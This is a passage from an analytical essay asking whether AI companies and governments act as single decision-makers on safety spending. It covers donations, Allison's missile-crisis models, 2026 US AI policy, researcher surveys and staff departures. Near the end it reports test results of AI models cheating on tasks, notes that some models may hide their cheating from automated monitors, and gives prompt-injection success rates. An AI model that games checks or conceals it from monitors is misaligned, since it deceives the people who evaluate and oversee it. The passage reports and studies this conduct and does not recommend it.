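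Leading the Future's behaviour suggests another cause. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the Illinois legislature had passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against Bores. A super PAC has no scarce researchers to keep happy, so it presumably wanted to look reasonable about laws it could no longer stop. OpenAI's executives may have had the same motive, since Curi's sources say that companies came to see some regulation as inevitable and tried to shape it. Alternatively, the group may have followed OpenAI, in which case the company's staff could have influenced both.

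OpenAI says its policies depend on what it sees in its technology. This explanation is the hardest to check, because outsiders can't see its unreleased models. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, so it can't explain the change in Illinois, which came before the end of June. It could help explain the late support for the California bill. These causes probably reinforced each other, since executives who expected regulation anyway had less reason to fight their staff over it.

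### Which side are the employees on?

Federal lobbying disclosures list a company's spending, its lobbyists and the bills they discussed, but not which side the lobbyists took. Campaign-finance records are more useful because they name individual donors and their employers. Mission Local analysed the records from January 2025 to June 2026. The table shows totals from its figures for the main AI groups and for two candidates who favour regulation, Bores and Scott Wiener of San Francisco.

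| Donors | To groups and candidates favouring regulation | To Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | – |
| Other Anthropic employees | $3.4 million | – |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | – | $25 million |
| Other OpenAI employees | $0.6 million | – |

Anthropic's chief executive and the employees who donated were on the same side, while OpenAI's president opposed the employees who donated there and spent about forty times as much as they did. Many of these employees own shares, and Reuters notes that federal rules could reduce AI companies' profits by slowing releases. An engineer who donates to get stricter laws passed may therefore lose some of the value of their shares as well as the donation, which is hard to explain if one assumes that everyone at a company shares its financial goals.

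Only a small minority of employees donate, however. Mission Local found that 45 Anthropic employees and 16 at OpenAI gave directly to Bores, or about 0.8% and 0.15% of staff by the LinkedIn headcounts that Trask used for the July letter. Transformer lists $5.29 million in political donations from individuals at Anthropic, about 78% of it from Amodei and five others. One of the five, Jan Leike, gave more than $600,000. He had failed to get enough chips for Superalignment at OpenAI, and is now helping to fund campaigns over laws that OpenAI will have to obey.

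Smaller gifts can still be valuable because a campaign can spend them on whatever it needs, including staff and rallies. An individual can give a candidate at most $7,000 across a primary and a general election. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $880,000 in such gifts from Anthropic employees and more than $300,000 from OpenAI employees by the end of March 2026. The records contain some errors, including one donor listed as an OpenAI employee despite having left for Anthropic in 2024.

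Party loyalty could also explain some of the donations, since Bores and Wiener are both Democrats. OpenAI employees gave only to Democrats in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*. But loyal Democrats could have given to hundreds of other candidates, and AnthroPAC, which Anthropic's employees fund, gave slightly more to Republicans than to Democrats.

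### Shareholders and the people who can outvote them

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever. The share price rose 17% that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. On these figures, the public bought only a little over 5% of the company.

Employees can now see what their shares are worth every day. Someone with $3 million of stock at the offer price had $3.5 million that evening, less than $3 million within a week and about $4.35 million by 4 December. If delaying a model lowered the company's value by 1%, an employee with $3 million in shares would lose $30,000, which might not change their mind about safety. If a much longer delay halved the company's value, they would lose $1.5 million. Shares therefore give staff much more reason to oppose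 a long delay than a short one. They also give staff a reason to prevent accidents that would frighten investors, but not necessarily dangers that investors ignore.

Public shareholders can complain about a delay or sell their shares, but the founders can outvote them and the trustees elect most of the directors. Amodei announced the six-week training delay 11 days after the offering, and four days later the shares were about 45% above the offer price. Too much else was happening in the market to tell what investors thought of the delay, but it clearly hadn't ruined the company.

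OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors and owned 26% of its shares after a restructuring in 2025. Microsoft owned about 27% but doesn't choose the board. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г*. The nonprofit is supposed to put safety first, but this gives it a financial reason to want very fast growth.

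Altman has repeatedly said that he owns no OpenAI shares, and Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) attributes his fortune largely to investments in other start-ups. By Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, he would bear none of the cost of a decision that harms the company, so he should be unusually free to ignore shareholders' wishes, whether he prefers caution or speed. But some of his other investments, such as those in fusion energy, might rise in value if AI companies buy more electricity.

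### Do investors make the companies alike?

Defenders of the single-actor model can reply that voting rights hardly matter when a company always needs more money. Investors and chip suppliers won't fund an enormously expensive model if they think its developer might decide not to release it. The companies still at the frontier would then be those that behave much like ordinary businesses, as in Alchian's argument about selection. They would resist expensive regulation or try to shape it to suit themselves. On this view, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023 mattered more than any of the board's rules.

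This is a good explanation of why both companies race, but a weaker one of their politics. *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* points out that the two companies share investors, yet Anthropic funded one side of the argument over regulation and OpenAI's president funded the other. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, but OpenAI still endorsed SB 315, which another group backed by the firm opposed. Anthropic may expect to profit from regulation. Gold reports that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to capture the regulators. Expected profit could explain the company's $40 million, but it explains less convincingly why its employees also gave their own money.

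Investors who own part of both companies might even prefer less racing. In the race model from 2013, an investor who cares only about money and owns 3% of the trailing company but none of the leader gets nothing if the leader wins, so their enmity is 1. If they also own 2% of an equally valuable leader, they get two-thirds as much when the leader wins as when the trailing company does, and their enmity falls to 1/3. If this investor controls the trailing company and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety could rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Investors would then make the companies alike by making both more careful. But they would need to control the companies, and they don't control Anthropic.

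## Do governments decide as one?

Race models usually treat each country as a single player, as they do each company, even though nobody owns a government and many constitutions divide power on purpose. Political scientists have argued about this assumption for more than fifty years, and their favourite test case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

### Three accounts of the missile crisis

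After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) explains these events three times, each with a different idea of what a government is.

A rational actor compares its options and picks the one that best serves its goals. This account explains the choice of a blockade well. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place, and an air strike or invasion might have started a war. A blockade showed that the United States was serious, used its naval strength close to home, and left the Soviet leader to decide whether to go further.

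Allison also described a government as a set of organisations that follow routines, an idea he took partly from Cyert and March's work on companies. The idea best explains why an air strike looked so unattractive. Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether a small strike could destroy the missiles. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a much larger attack and classed the missiles as mobile, so they couldn't promise to hit them all. Later analysis suggested that a small strike was more likely to work than the planners had thought. Their routines had shaped the options Kennedy chose from.

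Finally, a government can be a group of officials who bargain, and their decision may be one that none of them wanted at first. Officials' opinions depend heavily on their jobs, according to Allison. This account is best at explaining how Kennedy settled on a blockade. The military chiefs wanted an air strike, the defence secretary at first doubted that the missiles changed much, and Kennedy's brother Robert compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The advisers Kennedy trusted most came to support a blockade, and he followed them.

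Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, replied that the bargainers aren't equals. A president appoints the main officials, decides who comes to the meetings and can ignore all of them. Kennedy included his brother in the debate over missiles, although his brother's job as attorney general had little to do with them. Agencies may get their own way on matters the president neglects, but Krasner thought this reflected the president's priorities. He also worried that blaming the bureaucracy lets elected leaders escape responsibility.

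In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) criticised the logic of the models. They argued that Allison's rational state takes too little account of an opponent who is also planning ahead. Simple routines needn't produce simple behaviour, they noted, because several can interact in complicated ways. They also argued that the bargaining account includes so many factors that it is hard to say what it rules out, yet still neglects the president's authority. Finally, they distinguished three things that Allison had conflated: how many people decide, whether they share goals, and how well they reason. For example, two perfectly rational officials can disagree because they want different things, and one person deciding alone can follow a habit.

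Later evidence also counts against the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub studied what advisers told American presidents during Cold War crises. The advisers' jobs affected which information they emphasised, such as an enemy's politics or its weapons, but not which policies they promoted.

### How 90 days became 30

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit security flaws by itself, alarmed the Trump administration. Officials drafted an executive order asking companies to give federal agencies access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. Companies could refuse, and the draft explicitly ruled out licensing. The White House invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May, but President Trump cancelled it a few hours before.

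Three officials had briefed David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who signalled that he could accept the draft AI safety order. Late the night before the signing, Sacks objected that a voluntary system might become compulsory in practice. In the morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff, according to press reports summarised in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. The Washington Post also attributed Trump's decision to pull the order to calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but the one about Sacks is stronger because the other is disputed. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, say the two men spoke to Trump only after he had decided.

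On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker order that asks companies for up to 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). National security officials had wanted 90 days and companies had lobbied for about 14, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), so the result was much closer to the companies' figure. A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had secured the shorter period.

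Bargaining explains this better than routines do, but Sacks's job doesn't explain his view. He had left his White House post in March, and he changed his mind overnight without changing roles. Krasner could add that Trump chose to take the call and could have signed anyway.

Rivalry with China can't by itself explain why one side won, because it gave both sides an argument. Someone who treats the United States as a rational actor would point to Trump's explanation that he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The security officials faced the same rivalry but wanted three times as long for testing, which they saw as a way to find weaknesses before foreign hackers did.

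The order also changed the balance between agencies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been the government's main tester of new models. The May draft gave classified testing to the National Security Agency. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes this as spies replacing scientists. About a week after Trump signed the final version, the Wall Street Journal reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and others had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Some of their colleagues resented Cairncross's growing influence. A White House spokeswoman replied that "the entire administration is working closely together" (article republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

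### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 because the company wouldn't let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A government can therefore reduce safety investment by making it expensive for a company to keep its safeguards, even without cutting any budget.

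Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, along with Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products. Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising them. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after two of the three disputed measures had been taken (National Law Review, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026).

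On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed, because the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users.

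The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Congress had sent challenges under the second law directly to the Washington court, and that law doesn't require a supplier to have bad motives. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco result, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The judges also didn't divide neatly by party. President Biden appointed Lin and Trump nominated both judges in the Washington majority, but George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, nominated the dissenting judge.

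Hegseth's own behaviour is harder to explain as security policy. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, he had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology, and officials later continued to discuss using Mythos for sensitive work. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin thought none of this consistent with a real fear of sabotage. The two threats make more sense as pressure on the company to give in. So the Pentagon may have acted rationally, but towards a different goal from the one it stated. One can usually save a rational-actor account by assuming a different goal, which makes the account less informative.

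### Division or separation of powers?

Four days after the Washington ruling, Amodei went to the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, as did leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the one-page accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and give the results to a committee of independent directors. The accord isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

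The people involved described it in different ways. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) read this as a claim that the job was done. The text allows either reading because it mentions possible future laws without promising any.

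The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. The FTC had begun its investigation in the summer under its existing powers. It is unclear whether anyone in the White House encouraged the investigation.

Three major proposals were competing in Congress by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would also require approval before an advanced model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

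| Decision in 2026 | Who seems to have driven it | Could the president have settled it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing the testing order | Sacks and Trump | Yes |
| Stopping CAISI's public reports | Cairncross and other officials | Yes |
| Excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work | Hegseth and Trump | Yes |
| Striking down one designation | Judge Lin | No |
| Upholding the other designation | Judges Katsas and Rao | No, though he could have dropped it |
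| Agreeing the accord | Trump and six executives | Only the government's part |
| Subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI | The FTC | Unclear |
| Proposing rival bills | Individual members of Congress | No, though he can veto a bill |

The last column gives a rough way to tell a divided government from one working as its constitution intends. Trump had no legal power to give Lin orders or write Schiff's bill, so those disagreements reflect the ordinary separation of powers. The dispute over testing was a real division, because everyone in it worked for Trump or advised him, and he could have ended it at any time.

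The accord and the Pentagon's designation may be consistent, even though they look contradictory. A single decision-maker could want AI companies to audit themselves and military suppliers to accept the military's terms. In both cases, the government kept its freedom of action and left most of the cost of safety to the companies.

### Are the United States and China two players?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how rivalry could override all these differences. If leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, officials who want longer tests may lose the argument in both governments. The resulting race could end with one side overtaken, a war, or people losing control of AI.

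But Rendall and colleagues also judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, rivalry hasn't yet pushed both countries into the same behaviour. A defender of the single-actor model could reply that China has fewer advanced chips, so its government could be acting as one and still hold back because it expects to lose. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what Chinese leaders believe.

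Chinese policy involves more than one organisation. In April 2023 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules that would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of the data they trained chatbots on. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has studied how China makes these rules, describes a process in which scholars, think tanks and companies argue over drafts alongside ministries. Seven agencies issued the final version in July. Companies now only had to take effective measures to improve their data, and systems they didn't offer to the public were exempt. The rivalry with the United States hardly changed in those three months, so it is a poor explanation for why the rules were relaxed.

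Some Chinese experts also work with foreigners on the risks of frontier AI. China nominated a representative to the panel that advised the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were among the report's senior advisers. In 2025 Tsinghua and other Chinese universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions rather than a single government office.

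None of this shows that experts can slow China's most advanced AI projects. Rules about chatbots mostly concern what the public can read, and the Communist Party's leaders could overrule every ministry if they thought the country's security depended on speed. Outsiders also know much less about arguments in Beijing than about those in Washington, where officials regularly talk to reporters, and this may be part of why China looks more like a single player than the United States does.

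### When the shortcut works

We can most safely treat a government as one decision-maker in a short crisis, when a leader pays close attention and a few people carry out the decision. Having only a few people involved isn't enough, because they may disagree. When the administration used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department formally made the decision. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the actual process as a war of influence among Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and others. Wiles and Bessent soon pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, so the original restriction was not a settled US position.

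The shortcut also works for a treaty if only the final commitment matters. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the compute either could use to train one model. China would care whether American companies stayed under the limit, and hardly at all about which American officials had opposed it. But if the agreement were meant to last ten years, China would need to know something about American politics to judge whether it would. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

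Budgets for public testing fit the single-actor explanation much less well. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer says its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had almost six times as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million and puts it at one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80–90 million, although the leading American companies build far more powerful models than any British company. Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million gift to Leading the Future was larger than CAISI's budget.

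The low American figure for testing AI seems less deliberate than a single-actor explanation implies. On that explanation, the United States cares much less than Britain about testing. Some lawmakers wanted to authorise $100 million for CAISI, but a House rule stops a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million. This is Allison's government of routines, since the rule limited the amount whether or not most members thought it was enough. Total American spending may also be a good deal higher, because the figures leave out testing by the National Security Agency, which had taken a key part in the government's voluntary programme by August, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

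CAISI had other problems besides money. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. By November CAISI had a new name and an acting director who also ran its parent institute, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics feared political interference, while others thought being closer to Trump might bring CAISI more influence and money.

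Enforcement depends on such details even more than budgets do. The accord commits the companies to outside audits, but the administration hasn't said how it will check that they happen. Somebody also has to read the audits, understand them and persuade a person with power to act. A model of two governments bargaining over AI would leave out these steps, because it would treat the accord as a single American commitment. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but no law obliges companies or other agencies to listen to them. They seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it, and Transformer found that their results had little influence on the decision.

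## What person-by-person data can and cannot show

To explain safety spending by who got their way, we need evidence about particular people, such as their survey answers, signatures, job changes, interviews and emails. Researchers and reporters have collected a lot of evidence about what AI specialists believe, but very little about whether those beliefs changed what a company spent.

### Asking researchers what they want

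AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In December 2024 it emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading venues the year before. About a tenth replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 72% wanted more or much more AI safety research. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the answers predate the Hugging Face break-in and almost everything else that alarmed people that year.

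The respondents disagreed about speed. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace. So more than half of those who wanted more safety research didn't want to slow down, even if everyone who wanted a slower pace also wanted more safety research. This matters because companies seem to resist delay much more than paying for research.

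If the people who did not answer the survey email were evenly split on safety research, the true figure would be about 52% rather than 72%. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem. AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on, and AI Impacts thinks their researchers are probably under-represented. The leader of the surveys wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* to answer critics of the method, but no method can recover the opinions of people who were not invited.

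Other recent surveys have the same gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, nine of whom said they worked at a frontier AI company. *Expert Survey* (2025) included people from industry, but asked them to rate 105 research areas by importance and tractability, not to say how much a company should spend. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online, and nearly 40% wanted companies to slow frontier development, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, seems to describe the same survey and reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development. Even in a random sample of that size, a figure of 40% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

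In *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found a divide between company staff and academics. We therefore can't assume that the 72% in the AI Impacts survey applies inside OpenAI or Anthropic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. People at these companies hear about it constantly, so the figure might be too low for them, but they also own shares, which might have the opposite effect.

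### A majority that changes nothing

Even if someone surveyed a whole company and found that most of the staff wanted more safety spending, the company could still have good, or at least ordinary, reasons to keep its spending the same.

Imagine a company with 100 employees that gives 5% of its compute to safety research. Of the 100, 72 want to raise this to 10%, but they disagree about where the extra chips should come from. 24 would take them from training new models, 24 from serving customers, and 24 from other research. Each group would rather keep the present budget than take the chips from either of the other two sources. If the employees voted on the three plans one at a time, each plan would lose 76 to 24.

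In practice, a few executives would decide the budget. If there were five and three opposed the increase, support could grow from 72 employees to 97 without changing the budget.

The word "more" is also ambiguous. If the company's compute doubles from 100 units to 200 and safety research keeps its 5% share, safety research gets 10 units instead of 5. That would satisfy an employee who wanted more safety research, but not one who wanted safety to have a larger share.

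If a company's employees worry about AI safety but safety's share of the budget stays flat, competition isn't necessarily the reason. The employees may disagree about which teams should give up resources, lack the authority to decide, or be satisfied that safety spending is growing in absolute terms. Researchers would learn more by asking employees which team should lose chips, or how many weeks of delay they would accept.

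### Counting papers

Published research records what people did, and in that respect it is better evidence than opinions. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, found 80 papers and put each in one category.

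Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 10 were about robustness, meaning how well a model behaves in unusual situations, and 9 were about testing for dangerous capabilities. None were about controlling a model that might be working against its developer. That last figure certainly no longer reflects current effort, since OpenAI and Anthropic now run large systems to monitor their own agents.

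Delaney and colleagues also asked how each kind of research might benefit companies, through a better reputation, compliance with regulation or a more useful product. Human feedback makes chatbots more helpful, so a company that cared only about profit would have reason to study it. In a footnote, they add that the values of staff or leaders might lead a company to do more safety research than it would for these benefits alone, since all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks. They left values out of the analysis because they couldn't tell which research people with those values would favour, and because companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

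The footnote is about the question that divides individualists from defenders of the single-actor model, and we can't answer it from the 80 papers. To find the effect of values, we would need to know about work that a company paid for although it had little to gain. Interpretability may be such work, but the number of papers may not show how much effort companies put into it. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some robustness research could help attackers. If the companies published four-fifths of their interpretability projects and two-fifths of their robustness projects, the 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers would represent similar effort, about 24 and 25 projects.

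Papers also don't show what resources their writers lacked. The period covers all ten months that OpenAI's Superalignment team existed, and a paper by that team would count the same whether the team had received all the chips it requested or a tenth of them.

### Counting people

Headcounts based on job titles can misstate how much staff time goes to safety, even though they seem a more direct measure of it. Someone on a safety team may spend most of the week keeping a chatbot from being rude to customers, and a product engineer may spend it on security. The size of OpenAI's Superalignment team also didn't indicate how much compute it had.

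AI agents have made headcounts even less informative. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) compiles the companies' own figures on how much research they delegate to AI. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent work for every workday of human work. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

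Suppose a safety team and a product team have 25 people each. Each safety researcher uses two workdays of agent effort a day, and each product engineer uses eight. Including their own work, the safety team puts in 75 workdays a day and the product team 225. A day of an agent's work may not be worth a day of a person's, but the two teams' total effort clearly isn't equal.

A count of safety staff would also miss almost all of the effort that goes into monitoring, because that effort is computing power. Anthropic's automated monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

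Pistillo and colleagues also found that senior people still make the most important decisions, such as whether to start a costly training run or release a model. If AI agents take over more of the other work, the choices of a few executives and committee members may explain more of a company's safety spending than the size of its safety team does.

Job changes are easier to follow than effort, because people announce them or update their profiles. But a list of departures would mix different kinds of events. Jan Leike left OpenAI over access to chips and joined a competitor, while Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the AI race and quit the industry. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and blamed a weak safety culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, notes that Robinson isn't especially worried about human extinction.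 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the time Robinson resigned, and a database of job changes would not distinguish them from the people who chose to leave.

Moves between rival companies can also exaggerate a trend. If ten safety researchers leave one company for another, the difference in size between the two teams changes by 20, but the industry still has the same number of safety researchers.

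### People who choose to speak

In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 10% or more, and called that absurdly high.

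Palisade says the people it interviewed aren't representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recruited them through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that too many of them were members of safety teams. Palisade filmed 22 interviews and had published 12 of them.

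People who choose to take part can answer very differently from everyone else. Before a public event at Harvard about the dangers of AI, the typical audience member put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 40–60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5%. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, although the question had changed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime.

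The videos can mislead about where worried people work. Only one of the 12 speakers, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, while Anthropic employees made up 47% of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026. Both samples consist of people worried enough to act, but they give very different impressions of how many of them come from Anthropic.

Signing a letter takes much less effort than sitting for an interview. Only 70 of those signatories left a public comment, and outsiders can't find out whether the 267 who signed anonymously later resigned, donated or changed their minds. The signatures are good evidence that many employees accepted the letter's words, but poor evidence of how much any of them would give up.

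Testimony is more useful for learning what kinds of reasons people have. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risks. That is a reason to believe him about his own motives, but it also means current staff may be a skewed sample to ask whether safety work helps, because people who think it doesn't have had a reason to leave. Ladish left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far racing is a coordination problem, and that they could stop by themselves. One such person is enough to show that not all insiders accept the race models' account of their employers, but not how many reject it.

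Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of what she said because a lab pays her. Former employees could be biased too, because they may want to justify their decision to leave.

Leaks show us only what someone else chose to reveal. The two dozen people who spoke to Axios in November 2026 would be about 0.15% of the staff that LinkedIn lists for OpenAI and Anthropic. They may have been the best-informed people in either company or the angriest. Details also get lost as others repeat a story. In its subheading, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) attributes to 24 sources the view that their bosses are out of touch with the risks, but its article attributes that view to only some of them.

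The person who selects documents also has a purpose, so the documents may be less solid evidence than they seem. Ilya Sutskever compiled his seventy pages of messages to persuade OpenAI's directors that Altman was untrustworthy. If there were also messages in which Altman supported the safety team, Sutskever would have had little reason to include them. Lawyers select trial evidence in much the same way.

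### Two Google models

We can also compare the models a company releases. If the company has one attitude to safety, we might expect them to behave alike.

In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan published a tracker of its own safety tests. One test used 25 scenarios to check for cheating, where a model gets a good score without really doing the task.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
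| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of Google's two models differ by about 55 points, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's best model and Grok. A single rate for Google would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of its models. The other companies look much more uniform. Anthropic's two models have the same rate, and OpenAI's models took the first four places, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

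The gap between Google's two models doesn't show that different people were in charge of them or disagreed about safety. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation, so Google may have improved since then. The two models may also differ in size, cost or training. Gray Swan says models often learn to cheat in training, when developers reward them for passing a check. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that training techniques, as well as a model's capability, had a substantial effect on cheating.

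A single decision-maker could have chosen the gap. Google might reasonably spend more on making an expensive model reliable than a cheap one, because customers give the expensive model important work. The results are therefore evidence against treating a company as having a single level of safety, but much weaker evidence against treating it as a single decision-maker.

The ranking also depends on the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. In October, on a different cheating test called CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and Gemini 75%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org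 is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The article gives one figure for "Gemini", which is hard to interpret because two Gemini models can be 55 points apart.

Even a careful test can rank models wrongly if some hide their cheating better than others. AISI looked for cheating with an automated monitor and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. If one model cheats in 20% of runs and the monitor catches half of those cases, its measured rate will be 10%, which is lower than that of a model that cheats in 12% of runs and is caught every time.

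None of these figures measures spending. A company could spend heavily on safety and get poor results, or get good results by copying a cheap technique. To use the Google gap as evidence about people, a researcher would need to know who ran each model's training, what they asked for and what they got. Comparing models that the same company released at about the same time would also help.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

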